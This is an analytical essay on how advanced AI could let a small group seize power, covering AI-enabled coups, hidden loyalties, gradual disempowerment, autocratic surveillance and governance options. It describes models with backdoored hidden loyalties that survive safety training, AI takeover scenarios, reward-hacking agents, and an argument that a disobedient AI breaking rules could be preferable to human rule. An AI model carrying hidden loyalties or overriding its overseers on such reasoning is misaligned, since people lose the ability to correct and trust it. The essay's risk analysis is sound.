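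Both kinds depend on how other people react. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a crisis mainly want to avoid fighting each other, so they back whichever side they expect to win. A minority can therefore succeed if everyone else thinks it has already won. Similarly, a government that its own soldiers dislike can last for years because each soldier expects the others to defend it. Even control of the army may not be enough. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it.

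Anyone whose help a plot needs might block or expose it. If each person has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is about 2% with 200 people, 67% with 20 and 90% with five. Real people watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, and a plot can survive some refusals. But a plot that needs fewer people is clearly less likely to be stopped this way.

### What changes if AI can replace them

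The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million, according to Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The leaders of organisations this large have to persuade their staff that the work is good, or at least acceptable. With enough capable AI, they could get the same work done without having to persuade staff.

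Davidson thinks this makes executive coups in particular more plausible. A leader dismantling a democracy today has to hold together a broad coalition, and so needs justifications its members can accept. AI could replace reluctant officials and help the leader outmanoeuvre courts and political rivals, especially if they lacked equally good AI. The biggest change would be in the armed forces. American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect the same of each other, so a president who tried to overturn the constitution could expect little help from them. But Davidson says it might be legal under current law to build military robots that simply follow the president's orders.

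Human soldiers have different opinions about what is right, whereas copies of one model would probably all obey an order or all refuse it. Automated forces would therefore be very dangerous if somebody had trained them to obey one person, but they might be safer than human forces if their developer had trained them to reliably refuse illegal orders.

Employees can also check the people who run a company by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 when they brought Sam Altman back. But Claude already writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. The more of the research it also does, the less a walkout would harm whoever controlled the computers.

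### The risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups*

In April 2025 Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups*, which describes three factors that would make a small group more likely to seize power with AI.

One way a small group could seize power is through AI that is loyal to an office-holder. A government might openly build military or administrative systems that treat the head of state's wishes as final, and this could look like an ordinary chain of command. Building them would not require secrecy, but if the leader later gave an illegal order, no one would be left to refuse it.

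Another is a hidden loyalty, where a model behaves normally in tests and everyday work but secretly serves a particular person, company or foreign state. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. Davidson thinks that hidden loyalties in 10% of military systems might be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. So training most systems to stay out of politics wouldn't be much protection by itself. Researchers led by Anthropic reported in January 2024 that hidden behaviours they had deliberately trained into language models survived standard safety training. Unlike those researchers, an outside inspector wouldn't know what had been hidden.

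The third is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials with much better AI than anyone else could out-plan their opponents, and could hide a loyalty that weaker models couldn't detect. Developers already use models they haven't released. The danger depends on the size of the lead, which could grow quickly if AI took over AI research.

The evidence for all this is indirect, because no group has yet used AI to take over a country. Davidson and his co-authors instead combine the history of coups with reasoning about what future AI could do. That history is mixed, because military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, while executive coups are rare but do occur. Hungary was Davidson's best recent example of an elected leader removing checks on his power, but voters have since voted him out.

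Armies may also automate more slowly than offices. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI benefits from institutional conditions that may be missing in war, and that the complexity and uncertainty of conflict tend to frustrate ambitious military automation. AI has improved enormously since then, but the objection still has some force because it is more about the conditions of war than the quality of the algorithms. It is weaker for a seizure of power at home, where the opponents may be unarmed and the government already owns the roads, the police records and the telephone network.

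### Slower routes to the same place

A small group could also end up in charge without a coup. Hadshar's profile describes two slower routes, economic dominance and damage to public understanding. Hadshar expects these routes and coups to reinforce each other.

Democratic governments have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people work more productively and pay more taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, this reason would disappear. Elections might continue, but lobbying could distort them, and events might move too fast for a vote every few years to matter much.

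A company or country might even outgrow everyone else. No country now has more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company has as much as 1%. A country that began with a quarter and grew by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would need about 25 years to reach 99%, or about nine if it doubled its output every year. A company that began with 1% and doubled its output every year would need 14. Even at these extraordinary growth rates, others would have years to react, and the leader would need their land, minerals and customers. This route therefore seems less likely than an already rich company buying influence over an existing government.

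People can react only if they understand what is going on. Secrecy and the speed of progress could both prevent that, as could AI advisers biased towards the companies that built them, or lobbying tailored to each politician. 80,000 Hours calls undermining people's understanding the least studied of the routes to concentrated power. It probably wouldn't concentrate power by itself, but would mainly delay resistance to the other routes.

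The profile illustrates the combination with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The US government merges the country's AI projects under a council and gives Apex three of its nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's AI advisers, which quietly favour its interests. By 2035, executives from Apex and another company could openly take control of the council but don't need to. The story shows how each step could look reasonable to the people who agreed to it, though it doesn't make this outcome more probable.

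### When nobody seizes anything

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone trying to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought and would collapse if they neglected people completely. AI weakens both influences when it replaces people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If wages fell towards zero, most people would also lose their influence as customers, unless governments redistributed a great deal of money.

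Competition drives the process. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide faster, and a government that protects human jobs may fall behind one that doesn't. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on changing laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain comfortable but lose their influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. They also think that making each AI system do what its developer intends wouldn't be enough to prevent this, and that nobody yet has a plausible plan for doing so.

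Their argument has never been tested directly, because no society has ever managed without human labour. Governments that depend on oil revenue are probably the nearest precedent. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is. So a state's source of revenue matters, but institutions that exist before the money arrives can survive it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises gradual scenarios, because they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. If job losses caused mass unrest or a collapse in demand, investment in AI might stop before that loss of influence was complete.

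*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control, or drift, as unintentional and spread over many agents, with no single defining event. A deliberate coup leaves a particular group in command, whereas drift might leave a few owners in command, or nobody. The latter could happen if AI systems made the decisions and their nominal owners could no longer follow them. Even a careful group could contribute to drift, since each decision to hand work to AI might be sensible by itself.

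A deliberate seizure of power and a gradual drift also need different remedies. An inspector who finds a hidden loyalty can remove the model and prosecute whoever put it there, but drift has no culprit. Drift can also lead to a seizure, because a society that had already handed most government work to AI would be much easier for a small group to take over.

### Dictators who want to automate their subordinates

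Autocracies are the best place to look for evidence because their rulers have the strongest reasons to replace people with AI. Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue in *The AI Autocrat* (*Foreign Affairs*) that AI both strengthens dictators and endangers them. Gunitsky (2026) explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* the problem that AI seems to solve. A capable general can win wars but can also lead a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. AI might let them watch capable subordinates more closely or do without them.

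Some governments have used AI, or proposed using it, to monitor the people who work for them or to replace them. China's Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. The head of the Russian network RT has said that some of its presenters aren't real people, so they need no salary and can't be arrested. Last year Russia's digital minister suggested that AI could replace half the country's officials. This year the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

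These cases show that rulers want to automate their governments, but they are weaker evidence about whether automation works. The Russian and Emirati plans have only been announced, and officials defeated the Chinese system.

Gunitsky and Schneier expect the engineers who maintain such systems to become "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who ended up choosing emperors. A ruler who can't judge the engineers' work has to trust what their software reports, so the engineers could delay a warning or hide a threat without anyone noticing. When technical workers began to leave Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the government exempted those who stayed from conscription and subsidised their mortgages. Many autocracies also depend on foreigners. Gunitsky notes that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' giant new data centre under American law, and June's export order showed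 how suddenly Washington can cut off access.

This is a good objection to the idea that a dictator could soon rule alone, but it doesn't remove the danger. A handful of engineers can keep a plot secret far more easily than a large staff, and they might take power themselves. The objection also assumes AI will keep needing human engineers. Gunitsky expects this for the foreseeable future, though a prominent AI researcher told him otherwise. If AI takes over most AI research in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, it could probably do much of the maintenance too. The ruler's power would then depend mainly on whether the AI was really loyal.

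*AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that even artificial general intelligence doesn't promise a bureaucracy without people. But a ruler can weaken officials' ability to resist long before removing them all. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) describes officials who stall, leak and refuse to cooperate as quiet defenders of democracy, and warns that autocrats with AI surveillance will root them out unless democracies create new legal protections.

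### Why better surveillance still makes mistakes

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that a ruler who uses AI to predict who is dangerous faces a tradeoff that more data and better engineering can't remove. The ruler has to set a threshold for flagging people, and a low threshold flags many innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents.

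Serious opponents are hard for a ruler to identify because they are rare. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom 10,000 are organising against the government. A system that flags 99% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else will flag about a million people, only about one in a hundred of whom will be organisers. With a stricter threshold, it might wrongly flag only 10,000 people but catch only 7,000 of the organisers, leaving 3,000 free to continue.

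The article's evidence comes mainly from China. Since March 2022, large platforms there have had to register details of their recommendation algorithms and update them after changes. Anastasopoulos and Lian read this as a continual struggle over which errors the state will accept. They also describe a cycle in which officials tighten controls, cause a backlash and then suddenly loosen them. Local officials enforced strict covid lockdowns for nearly three years, until protests spread across the country in November 2022. Beijing announced its largest relaxation on 7 December. Economic and administrative strain also contributed, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of surveillance. The platform filings are evidence that the state cares about the algorithms' settings, but they don't show how many people it wrongly accuses.

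Better AI could reduce both kinds of error, even if it never eliminated them. More importantly, a backlash harms a ruler who needs people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If machines replaced people in these roles, the ruler could more easily tolerate a million false accusations. The calibration problem is therefore strong evidence about today's autocracies but weaker evidence about a fully automated one.

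For now, enforcement depends on people. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", because the people who carry out a regime's threats can shirk or defect. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* notes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still takes to the streets, although surveillance may be preventing some protests.

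### Opponents have the tools too

A ruler's advantage also depends on what everyone else can use. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report that the average digital repression score across countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. They see AI as a big cause because it makes searching messages, bank records and camera footage fast and cheap. But the score also covers internet shutdowns and ordinary censorship, so the rise doesn't show how much AI contributed.

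They also give cases in which technology helped the other side. In Hungary, people exposed corruption and got around state-controlled media, which helped unseat a powerful leader in an election. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters used smartphones and social media to organise against nepotism, and both countries' leaders lost office. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* describes activists who have also begun to use AI agents.

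These cases are encouraging, but they mostly involve cheap tools that everyone could buy. In Bangladesh, phones helped bring protesters into the streets, but the outcome also depended on soldiers who could refuse to shoot. In August 2024, the army's leaders reportedly decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and the prime minister fled the next day. An automated force might not have refused, and protesters with ordinary chatbots could do little against a government with far stronger AI.

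### What keeps power spread out

Rival developers are the main obstacle to a small group gaining exclusive access to the best AI. The top three American companies are within about three months of one another, so a company that tried to use its best model against the government would face a government with models almost as good. Competition also gives ordinary customers access to stronger AI. This protection would fail if one company pulled far ahead, or if a government merged the developers into a single project, which might make the race safer but also make a coup easier.

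Rival branches of government matter most against an executive coup. Courts can rule against a leader, a legislature can withhold money, and states or provinces have their own police and officials. Leaders who carry out executive coups usually weaken these bodies first, which took years in Venezuela. AI could speed this up if the executive had much better systems than the courts and legislature.

Most powerful people also have a strong interest in preventing a single winner, because billionaires, senators and generals all have a lot to lose if somebody else can ignore them. 80,000 Hours considers this one of the best reasons for optimism. But the rich and powerful may still join a side that looks unbeatable, just as soldiers, in Singh's account, join the side they expect to win. They are much more likely to resist if they learn about the danger early and know that others have too.

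Even the technology's unreliability gives some protection. A would-be dictator who isn't sure the AI is aligned might hesitate to depend on it, because it could turn on its owner. Someone who underestimates this risk wouldn't hesitate, so this protection works best against well-informed people.

### Early signs and safeguards

Most of the proposals in *AI-Enabled Coups* and Hadshar's profile are meant to prevent any small group from secretly controlling powerful AI. The table pairs the main proposals with signs that the danger is growing.

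| Danger | Early sign | Proposed safeguard | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI loyal to an office-holder | Military or police AI treats one person's orders as final | Train official AI to obey the law, and divide control over it | The leader may change the law or choose who interprets it |
| Hidden loyalties | A few staff can alter a model without leaving a record | Independent audits and strict security during training | Tests may miss a well-hidden loyalty |
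| Exclusive access | A few people keep the best model to themselves | Share it with the legislature, auditors and other trusted bodies | More people could steal or misuse it |
| Economic dominance | A few AI companies pay most of a government's taxes | Spread data centres and access among more countries and companies | The leader may still grow faster |
| Damage to public understanding | Officials rely on advice from the AI of companies they oversee | Compulsory disclosure, and AI tools that help people reason and coordinate | The companies may have better tools |

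The military sign deserves the most attention, because a mistake there would be the hardest to reverse. This year's agreements to put AI on American military networks limit it to lawful uses. The next questions are who decides what is lawful during a crisis, and whether the AI would refuse an order that a court had forbidden. Keeping people in charge of the use of force would preserve more of the old check on seizing power, but only if there were enough of them and they had the time and information to refuse orders.

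Detecting drift requires other measurements. In 2024, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided more than four-fifths of US federal revenue. If that share fell steadily and labour's share of national income also fell from 60%, this would suggest that the government depended less on its citizens. Cutting officials would be more worrying if AI replaced those who can block a decision, such as lawyers and auditors, than if it replaced those who type up forms.

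Protecting whistleblowers is one of the cheapest safeguards and would help with most of these dangers. It depends on insiders who know what is going on, so it works best while companies and agencies still have large staffs. Those insiders must also be willing to speak up, which is one reason the October dismissals at OpenAI matter beyond that company.

Some safeguards could backfire. Hadshar warns that publicity may give ambitious people ideas, or lead rival groups to try to seize power before the others do. Stronger government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for an official to do so. That last risk is smaller if Congress and the courts get access to the same systems and audit results as the president, and if the auditors don't all report to one person.

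## Judge the motives of those likely to gain control

If AI replaced the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whom rulers now have to keep content, the rulers' own motives would matter much more. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) provides some evidence for this. It covers 57 national leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes, so the timing of their deaths had little to do with the economy. Economic growth tended to change after an autocrat died, but much less after a democratic leader died.

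Those who win control of AI could have worse motives than a careful group because ruthless people may be more likely to reach the top, or because power may make people worse once they have it. Screening candidates can help with the first problem but does little about the second, which requires limits on what the winner can do.

### Who reaches the top

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on four "dark" personality traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, boldness and a lack of guilt) and sadism. People with these traits may be over-represented among leaders, because they often crave power and have fewer scruples about how they get it.

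In the best-known study of this in business, *Corporate Psychopathy* (2010), Babiak, Neumann and Hare assessed 203 professionals whom their companies had picked for management training. Eight of them, or 3.9%, reached the usual threshold for psychopathy, compared with perhaps 1% of the general population. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Companies rated the professionals with higher psychopathy scores better on charisma and strategic thinking but worse on teamwork and management. We would expect this pattern if psychopathy helped people win promotion without making them good at the job.

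A later review, *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), combined 92 samples and found a much weaker link, with a correlation of about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. If psychopathy and success both followed a bell curve, the most psychopathic 1% of people would make up about 1.6% of the most successful 1% at that correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, they would make up about 13%.

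The correlation is probably much higher for people who seize countries than for managers, though nobody has measured it. Althaus and Baumann point out that where murder and betrayal are normal, anyone reluctant to commit them is at a considerable disadvantage. So the route to control matters a lot, because building a company or winning an election selects less strongly for ruthlessness than taking over by force.

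### What power does to people

*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015) gives some support to the idea that power corrupts. In its experiments, volunteers acting as leaders divided real money between themselves and their followers, and could increase their own share by choosing an option that left the group as a whole with less. In an experiment with 478 people, leaders did this more when they had more followers and more options to choose from. In another, with 240 people, those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time. Picking honest leaders may therefore not be enough to prevent corruption.

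The kind of power seems to matter too. *Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not* (Cislak et al., 2018) surveyed three groups of 793, 445 and 557 people. Those with more power over others were more aggressive or exploitative, while those with more control over their own lives were less so. But it's hard to tell from surveys like these whether power made people more aggressive or aggressive people sought more power.

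Other well-known findings have not held up. In 2006 Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had just recalled a time when they had power were worse at taking another person's perspective. Many Labs 3, a joint project by many laboratories, repeated one of these experiments with more than 2,600 students and found almost no effect. In 2010 a study of 42 people reported that standing in a "power pose" changed their hormones and made them take more risks. Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried this with 200 people, who felt more powerful but showed no change in hormones or risk-taking.

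None of these experiments gave anybody lasting power, let alone power that nobody could take away, so we have to judge the effects of such power from history and from reasoning about incentives. 80,000 Hours argues that even well-meaning rulers could lose their incentive to look after other people once their position was secure, even if their personality didn't change. They could ignore other people's interests whenever those became inconvenient, without facing any consequences.

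### Malevolent and fanatical rulers

Althaus and Baumann are most worried about people with very high levels of the dark traits, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They admit that historians may look harder for signs of bad character in leaders who did great harm. Instability and ideology also contributed to these leaders' atrocities. But personality seems to have mattered too, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev inherited much of Stalin's ideology and did far less damage.

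Malevolent people can be hard to recognise. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, then added, "I don't think that I am wrong about Stalin." Psychologists often study psychopaths in prison, but the most dangerous ones may be callous people with good self-control, who are never arrested. Because malevolent people can lie on a questionnaire, Althaus and Baumann want tests that are harder to manipulate, and suggest asking a person's former colleagues. They also expect malevolent people to take more risks and ignore warning signs while building AI, so bad motives and carelessness would often go together.

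A fanatic may be sincere and even willing to die for a cause. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, hate those they see as evil, and will use any means against them. It attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, about 174 million, to fanatical actors, and less than 3% to democracies. Most of the fanatical leaders it discusses took power through violent coups or revolutions.

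One commenter on the essay objects that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism owed more to an imbalance of power than to ideology. The reply is that American dominance from about 1990 to 2015 coincided with relatively few wars between states, so the values of the strongest side matter too. Both could be right, because an imbalance makes mass killing possible without making it inevitable. The essay's figures depend on many debatable classifications, and they measure how much harm fanatics did, not how likely one is to gain control of AI. According to the essay, the most fanatical regimes have almost no chance of catching up with the leading AI companies.

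The essay also reports a survey about extreme punishment. It included 3,082 adults in six countries, but only 1,084 met the conditions for inclusion in the results. Of these, 11–14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan consistently favoured creating a hell where some people would suffer forever, as did 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These figures probably overstate how many people would do it, because the questions were abstract and some participants may have clicked through without thinking. But even if the true share is much smaller, it would be alarming if one of those people controlled a superintelligence.

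A fanatic with access to a very capable AI might not learn better. The essay imagines the leader of a theocracy who gets a superintelligence in 2040, after overseeing the torture and execution of thousands. If he learned the truth, he would see that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI devoted to his wishes might spare him this and reshape the world to fit his beliefs. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* raises a similar worry about sadists, who may value other people's suffering for its own sake and might not stop if they knew more.

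Somebody who gains control of advanced AI through business or elections has perhaps a 3% chance of being malevolent or fanatical in this sense, while somebody who seizes it by force might have a 20% chance. Both numbers are guesses, but the difference between them is easier to defend than either number. More ordinary motives are far more likely, with perhaps a 70% chance that whoever gains control will put more weight on profit, power or national advantage than a careful group would, because companies and governments mostly reward their leaders for winning.

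### Would it be better if an AI took over?

Davidson, who helped write *AI-Enabled Coups*, thinks a person who used AI to take over the world could be an even worse ruler than an AI that took over by itself (*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Forethought, 2025).

Davidson first compares typical people with typical AI systems. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still does when nobody is watching. Developers can watch an AI throughout its training and work hard to reward kindness and honesty. He therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

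But neither an AI nor a person who took over would be average. If an AI took over, its training must have failed in some important way. Davidson thinks it might be disobedient but still have fairly good values, since an AI could care about people and break rules to help them. A person who took over would probably be more selfish and ruthless than most, and might also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which seems less likely for an AI. Davidson also expects an AI that could take over to make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad, but presents this only as a rough note.

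Whether a human takeover is better than an AI takeover depends heavily on the chance of a terrible ruler. Suppose a human takeover has a 90% chance of a future worth 40 points and a 10% chance of one worth −100, for an average of 26. An AI takeover is worth 60 if the AI has mostly good values and 0 if it doesn't, so it is better on average if the AI has more than a 43% chance of having mostly good values. If the chance of a terrible ruler is 20%, the human average falls to 12, and the AI takeover is better if the chance of mostly good values is above 20%.

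The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, where several readers replied that its argument works only if alignment is easy. A capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns the reward. We could then infer little from its kindness about what it would do with absolute power. Davidson himself warns that future systems will get much of their training from automated tasks, such as writing software, which reward success more than kindness. The cheating by OpenAI's agents this year makes his warning look more serious.

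Other readers point out that an AI with strange goals might have no use for people. Nearly every human ruler wants to be loved, admired or feared, so some people would survive, and their lives might improve later. One reader answers that past conquerors needed followers, while a ruler with advanced AI could replace them with artificial companions. That is possible, but most people care about at least their family or nation, so extinction seems more likely if an AI rules than if a person does. Survival would be a much smaller advantage if the human ruler had made later change impossible.

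The two kinds of takeover might also be hard to tell apart. A person who seized power would depend on AI for information, planning and force, and could end up approving decisions they no longer understood.

### If nobody can control a superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think comparing good and bad rulers is mostly irrelevant. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect humanity to lose control of superhuman AI by default.

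A little algebra shows when it stops mattering who the builder is. Let a be the chance that a builder keeps control of its AI, and g the value of the future if it does, from 0 to 100. Count a loss of control as 0. If 1 stands for a careful group and 2 for a careless, more selfish actor, the careful group's advantage is

a₁g₁ − a₂g₂ = (a₁ − a₂)g₁ + a₂(g₁ − g₂).

The part with a₁ − a₂ comes from taking more care, and the part with g₁ − g₂ comes from having better goals. In the table, the future is assumed to be worth 80 under the careful group and 40 under the other actor.

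| Alignment | Careful group keeps control | Other actor keeps control | Advantage from care | Advantage from goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 4 | 36 |
| Hard | 50% | 20% | 24 | 8 |
| Almost impossible | 2% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Care matters more than goals when alignment is hard but possible. The last row is the only one where it makes almost no difference who builds the AI. Davidson's argument also changes the table by giving an AI takeover a value above 0. If that value were higher than 40, the world would be better off if the selfish actor lost control.

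Lawfare considers Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis unproven. It depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what happens before anybody builds a superhuman system. A sympathetic *Book Review* on LessWrong expresses less certainty than they do, but still says everyone would probably die if somebody built superintelligence under "anything like current conditions". Those conditions could change, for instance if developers had more time for safety research, so the last row may not always apply.

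Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, motives would still affect whether anyone builds one. Stopping would mean giving up profit, fame or military advantage. A well-informed leader who cared mostly about winning might accept a 20% risk of disaster that a careful one would refuse.

### Whether rule by a few could turn out well

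80,000 Hours gives three reasons why extreme concentration of power might still have a tolerable outcome, though it doesn't find them very convincing. AI could create so much wealth that rulers could make everyone rich. Rulers who were sure of staying in power would have less reason to censor or torture people. And the winners might be decent people who took power reluctantly, to stop a dangerous race.

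The argument from wealth is the most persuasive. World output is now roughly $14,000 per person a year. If the economy grew a hundredfold and the population stayed the same, a ruler could give everybody $14,000 a year and keep 99% of output. Even a very selfish person might do this to be popular.

But greater wealth makes only some kinds of generosity easier. One of Davidson's readers notes that people in rich countries keep wanting more and give little to strangers. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of wealth brings the same extra satisfaction. As people get richer, giving away a fixed amount then reduces their satisfaction less, but giving away 1% of their wealth always reduces it by the same amount. So we could expect a selfish ruler to provide a decent minimum more readily than a fair share. People would also depend entirely on the ruler's continued goodwill.

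Secure rulers might also be less brutal, because much repression serves to keep the ruler in power. But security wouldn't reduce repression driven by spite or fanaticism, and a sadist or religious extremist who no longer feared a revolt could go further.

A comfortable future might also fall far short of what is possible. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) starts from the view that only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. People with different values might still reach such a future through bargaining. For example, people who care most about happiness and people who care most about wisdom could build a society with plenty of both. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists intense concentration of power among the things that could prevent such deals, because a ruler with all the power has no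 need to bargain. It also raises a concern about a world with many powers, where groups might threaten each other with terrible outcomes and sometimes carry out the threats. A single ruler would avoid this danger, having no rivals to threaten.

A ruler could also ask AI systems for advice, which might be wiser than any human adviser's. But somebody has to decide what such a system treats as wise. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, William MacAskill and Rob Wiblin observe that a few people at a few companies now have primary responsibility for AI systems' personalities. If those people also ruled, or answered to the ruler, the AI might share the ruler's blind spots. A ruler who disliked good advice could ignore it or retrain the AI.

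Nobody could correct the mistakes that remained. Suppose a ruler has to make 20 independent decisions of lasting importance and gets each right 95% of the time. The chance of getting all of them right is about 36%. If other people could catch and reverse four out of five errors, the chance that no error would be left standing is about 82%. Real decisions depend on one another, so these numbers are only an illustration, but they show why being right most of the time isn't enough.

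Moral mistakes are especially hard to notice for the people making them. 80,000 Hours asks what would have happened if the Romans or the Victorians had been able to make their moral blind spots permanent. Dictators have always died, which gave their successors a chance to change course, but AI could keep enforcing a ruler's values long after the ruler's death. A thoughtful ruler might reflect more than a divided society would, but would still draw on a narrow range of experience.

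### The careful group's own motives

A careful group could create the kind of danger it set out to prevent. Its members may feel a duty to seize power if they believe that a reckless company is about to destroy the world, and they might be right about the company. But an ambitious group would give the same explanation, so outsiders can learn very little from a group's claim that it is reluctant to take power. Even the group's members may not know how they will behave later, as the honest leaders in Bendahan's experiment probably didn't.

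Good intentions and a reputation for reason have not always prevented atrocities. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites Indonesia in 1965–66, where between 500,000 and a million people died in mass killings that Western powers encouraged and supported by sharing intelligence. Those powers saw themselves as defenders of freedom. Another reader concludes more generally that anyone's values can drift, so a powerful group will stay benevolent only if others have enough power to keep it in check.

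The careful group may also mistake disagreement for bad motives. About 170,000 people die every day, so someone who expects AI to cure diseases can reasonably count every month of delay as a serious harm. An elected leader who puts national security first may be doing what voters asked for. Some people would rather AI followed their religion than the views of a few researchers in California. If the group could label all of these people reckless or fanatical, it would have an excuse to ignore most of humanity.

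Some motives are still much worse than others, and we can judge them better by how people treat their opponents than by what they want. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with Martin Luther King, who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence. We can apply the same test to anyone who wants to control AI, including the people who worry most about its dangers. A group that would give up a plan because well-informed outsiders refused to accept it is much safer to trust than one that would go ahead anyway, believing it was for everyone's good.

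## Compare arrangements for sharing or limiting control

Well-informed outsiders can refuse a group's plan only if they have the power to stop it. Most proposals for sharing or limiting control of AI are meant to give someone that power, but they differ on who should have it and how many AI projects should exist.

### The three outcomes Sam Altman described

In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three outcomes discussed in the industry, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. He prefers the one in which an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency enforces safety standards. In another, which he named after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the leading developers in effect merge into one organisation like the European physics laboratory CERN and share new models with the countries that cooperate. In the last, one company builds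 self-improving AI first, grows rich from it and "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals need. Altman called this clearly bad and said he had included it only for completeness.

Altman named the last outcome after Yudkowsky, who has given destroying the world's AI chips as an example of what a well-aligned AI might have to do to stop others from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky now wants an international halt instead. Some employees thought Altman was taking a dig at Anthropic. The outcome is an extreme form of the plan for a careful team to go first. It would end the race, but nobody could correct the winner's mistakes, and a country whose chips stopped working would probably treat that as an attack.

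Altman said OpenAI would have to decide within a year which outcome to work for, and that it couldn't let competitors gain on it in the meantime. So a company can sincerely prefer an inspectorate and still keep racing until one exists.

Altman and two colleagues proposed an AI inspectorate in May 2023, with powers to inspect systems, demand audits and track the use of chips and energy. The IAEA, which has about 2,500 staff, can inspect nuclear sites and report violations, but only governments can punish a country. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend on governments willing to cut off a violator's access to chips or customers, and it might have only months to find a violation.

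### Six arrangements compared

The table leaves out the outcome Altman rejected and adds several he didn't mention. One of them, open global investment, would let people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that build AGI.

| Arrangement | Who decides | If they are careless | If they are ill-intentioned | Governance capacity needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One national or Western project | One government and the project's managers | No rival at home can expose the mistake | Very few people can stop them | High, in one government |
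| One international project | Member governments, by vote | Members can object if they have their own experts | Members can block abuse, unless the host country seizes the project | Very high, and spread over several countries |
| Several companies under common rules | Each company, within a regulator's limits | The regulator has to notice and stop them | Rivals and the government have similar AI | High, and permanent |
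| Open global investment | Boards, shareholders and the host government | Shareholders may want speed too, so safety depends on the rules | Shareholders can sue or sell | Moderate, if courts work well |
| Wide release of weights | Anyone with enough chips | Nobody can recall the model | Nobody has a monopoly, but criminals have the model too | Low to release, very high to defend against misuse |
| Ban until safety is shown | The governments that enforce it | Only secret projects can be careless | A cheat could gain a large lead | Very high, wherever there are many chips |

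### One national or Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if Western countries centralised AGI development, probably under the US government. They find it very unclear whether this would be good or bad, but tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

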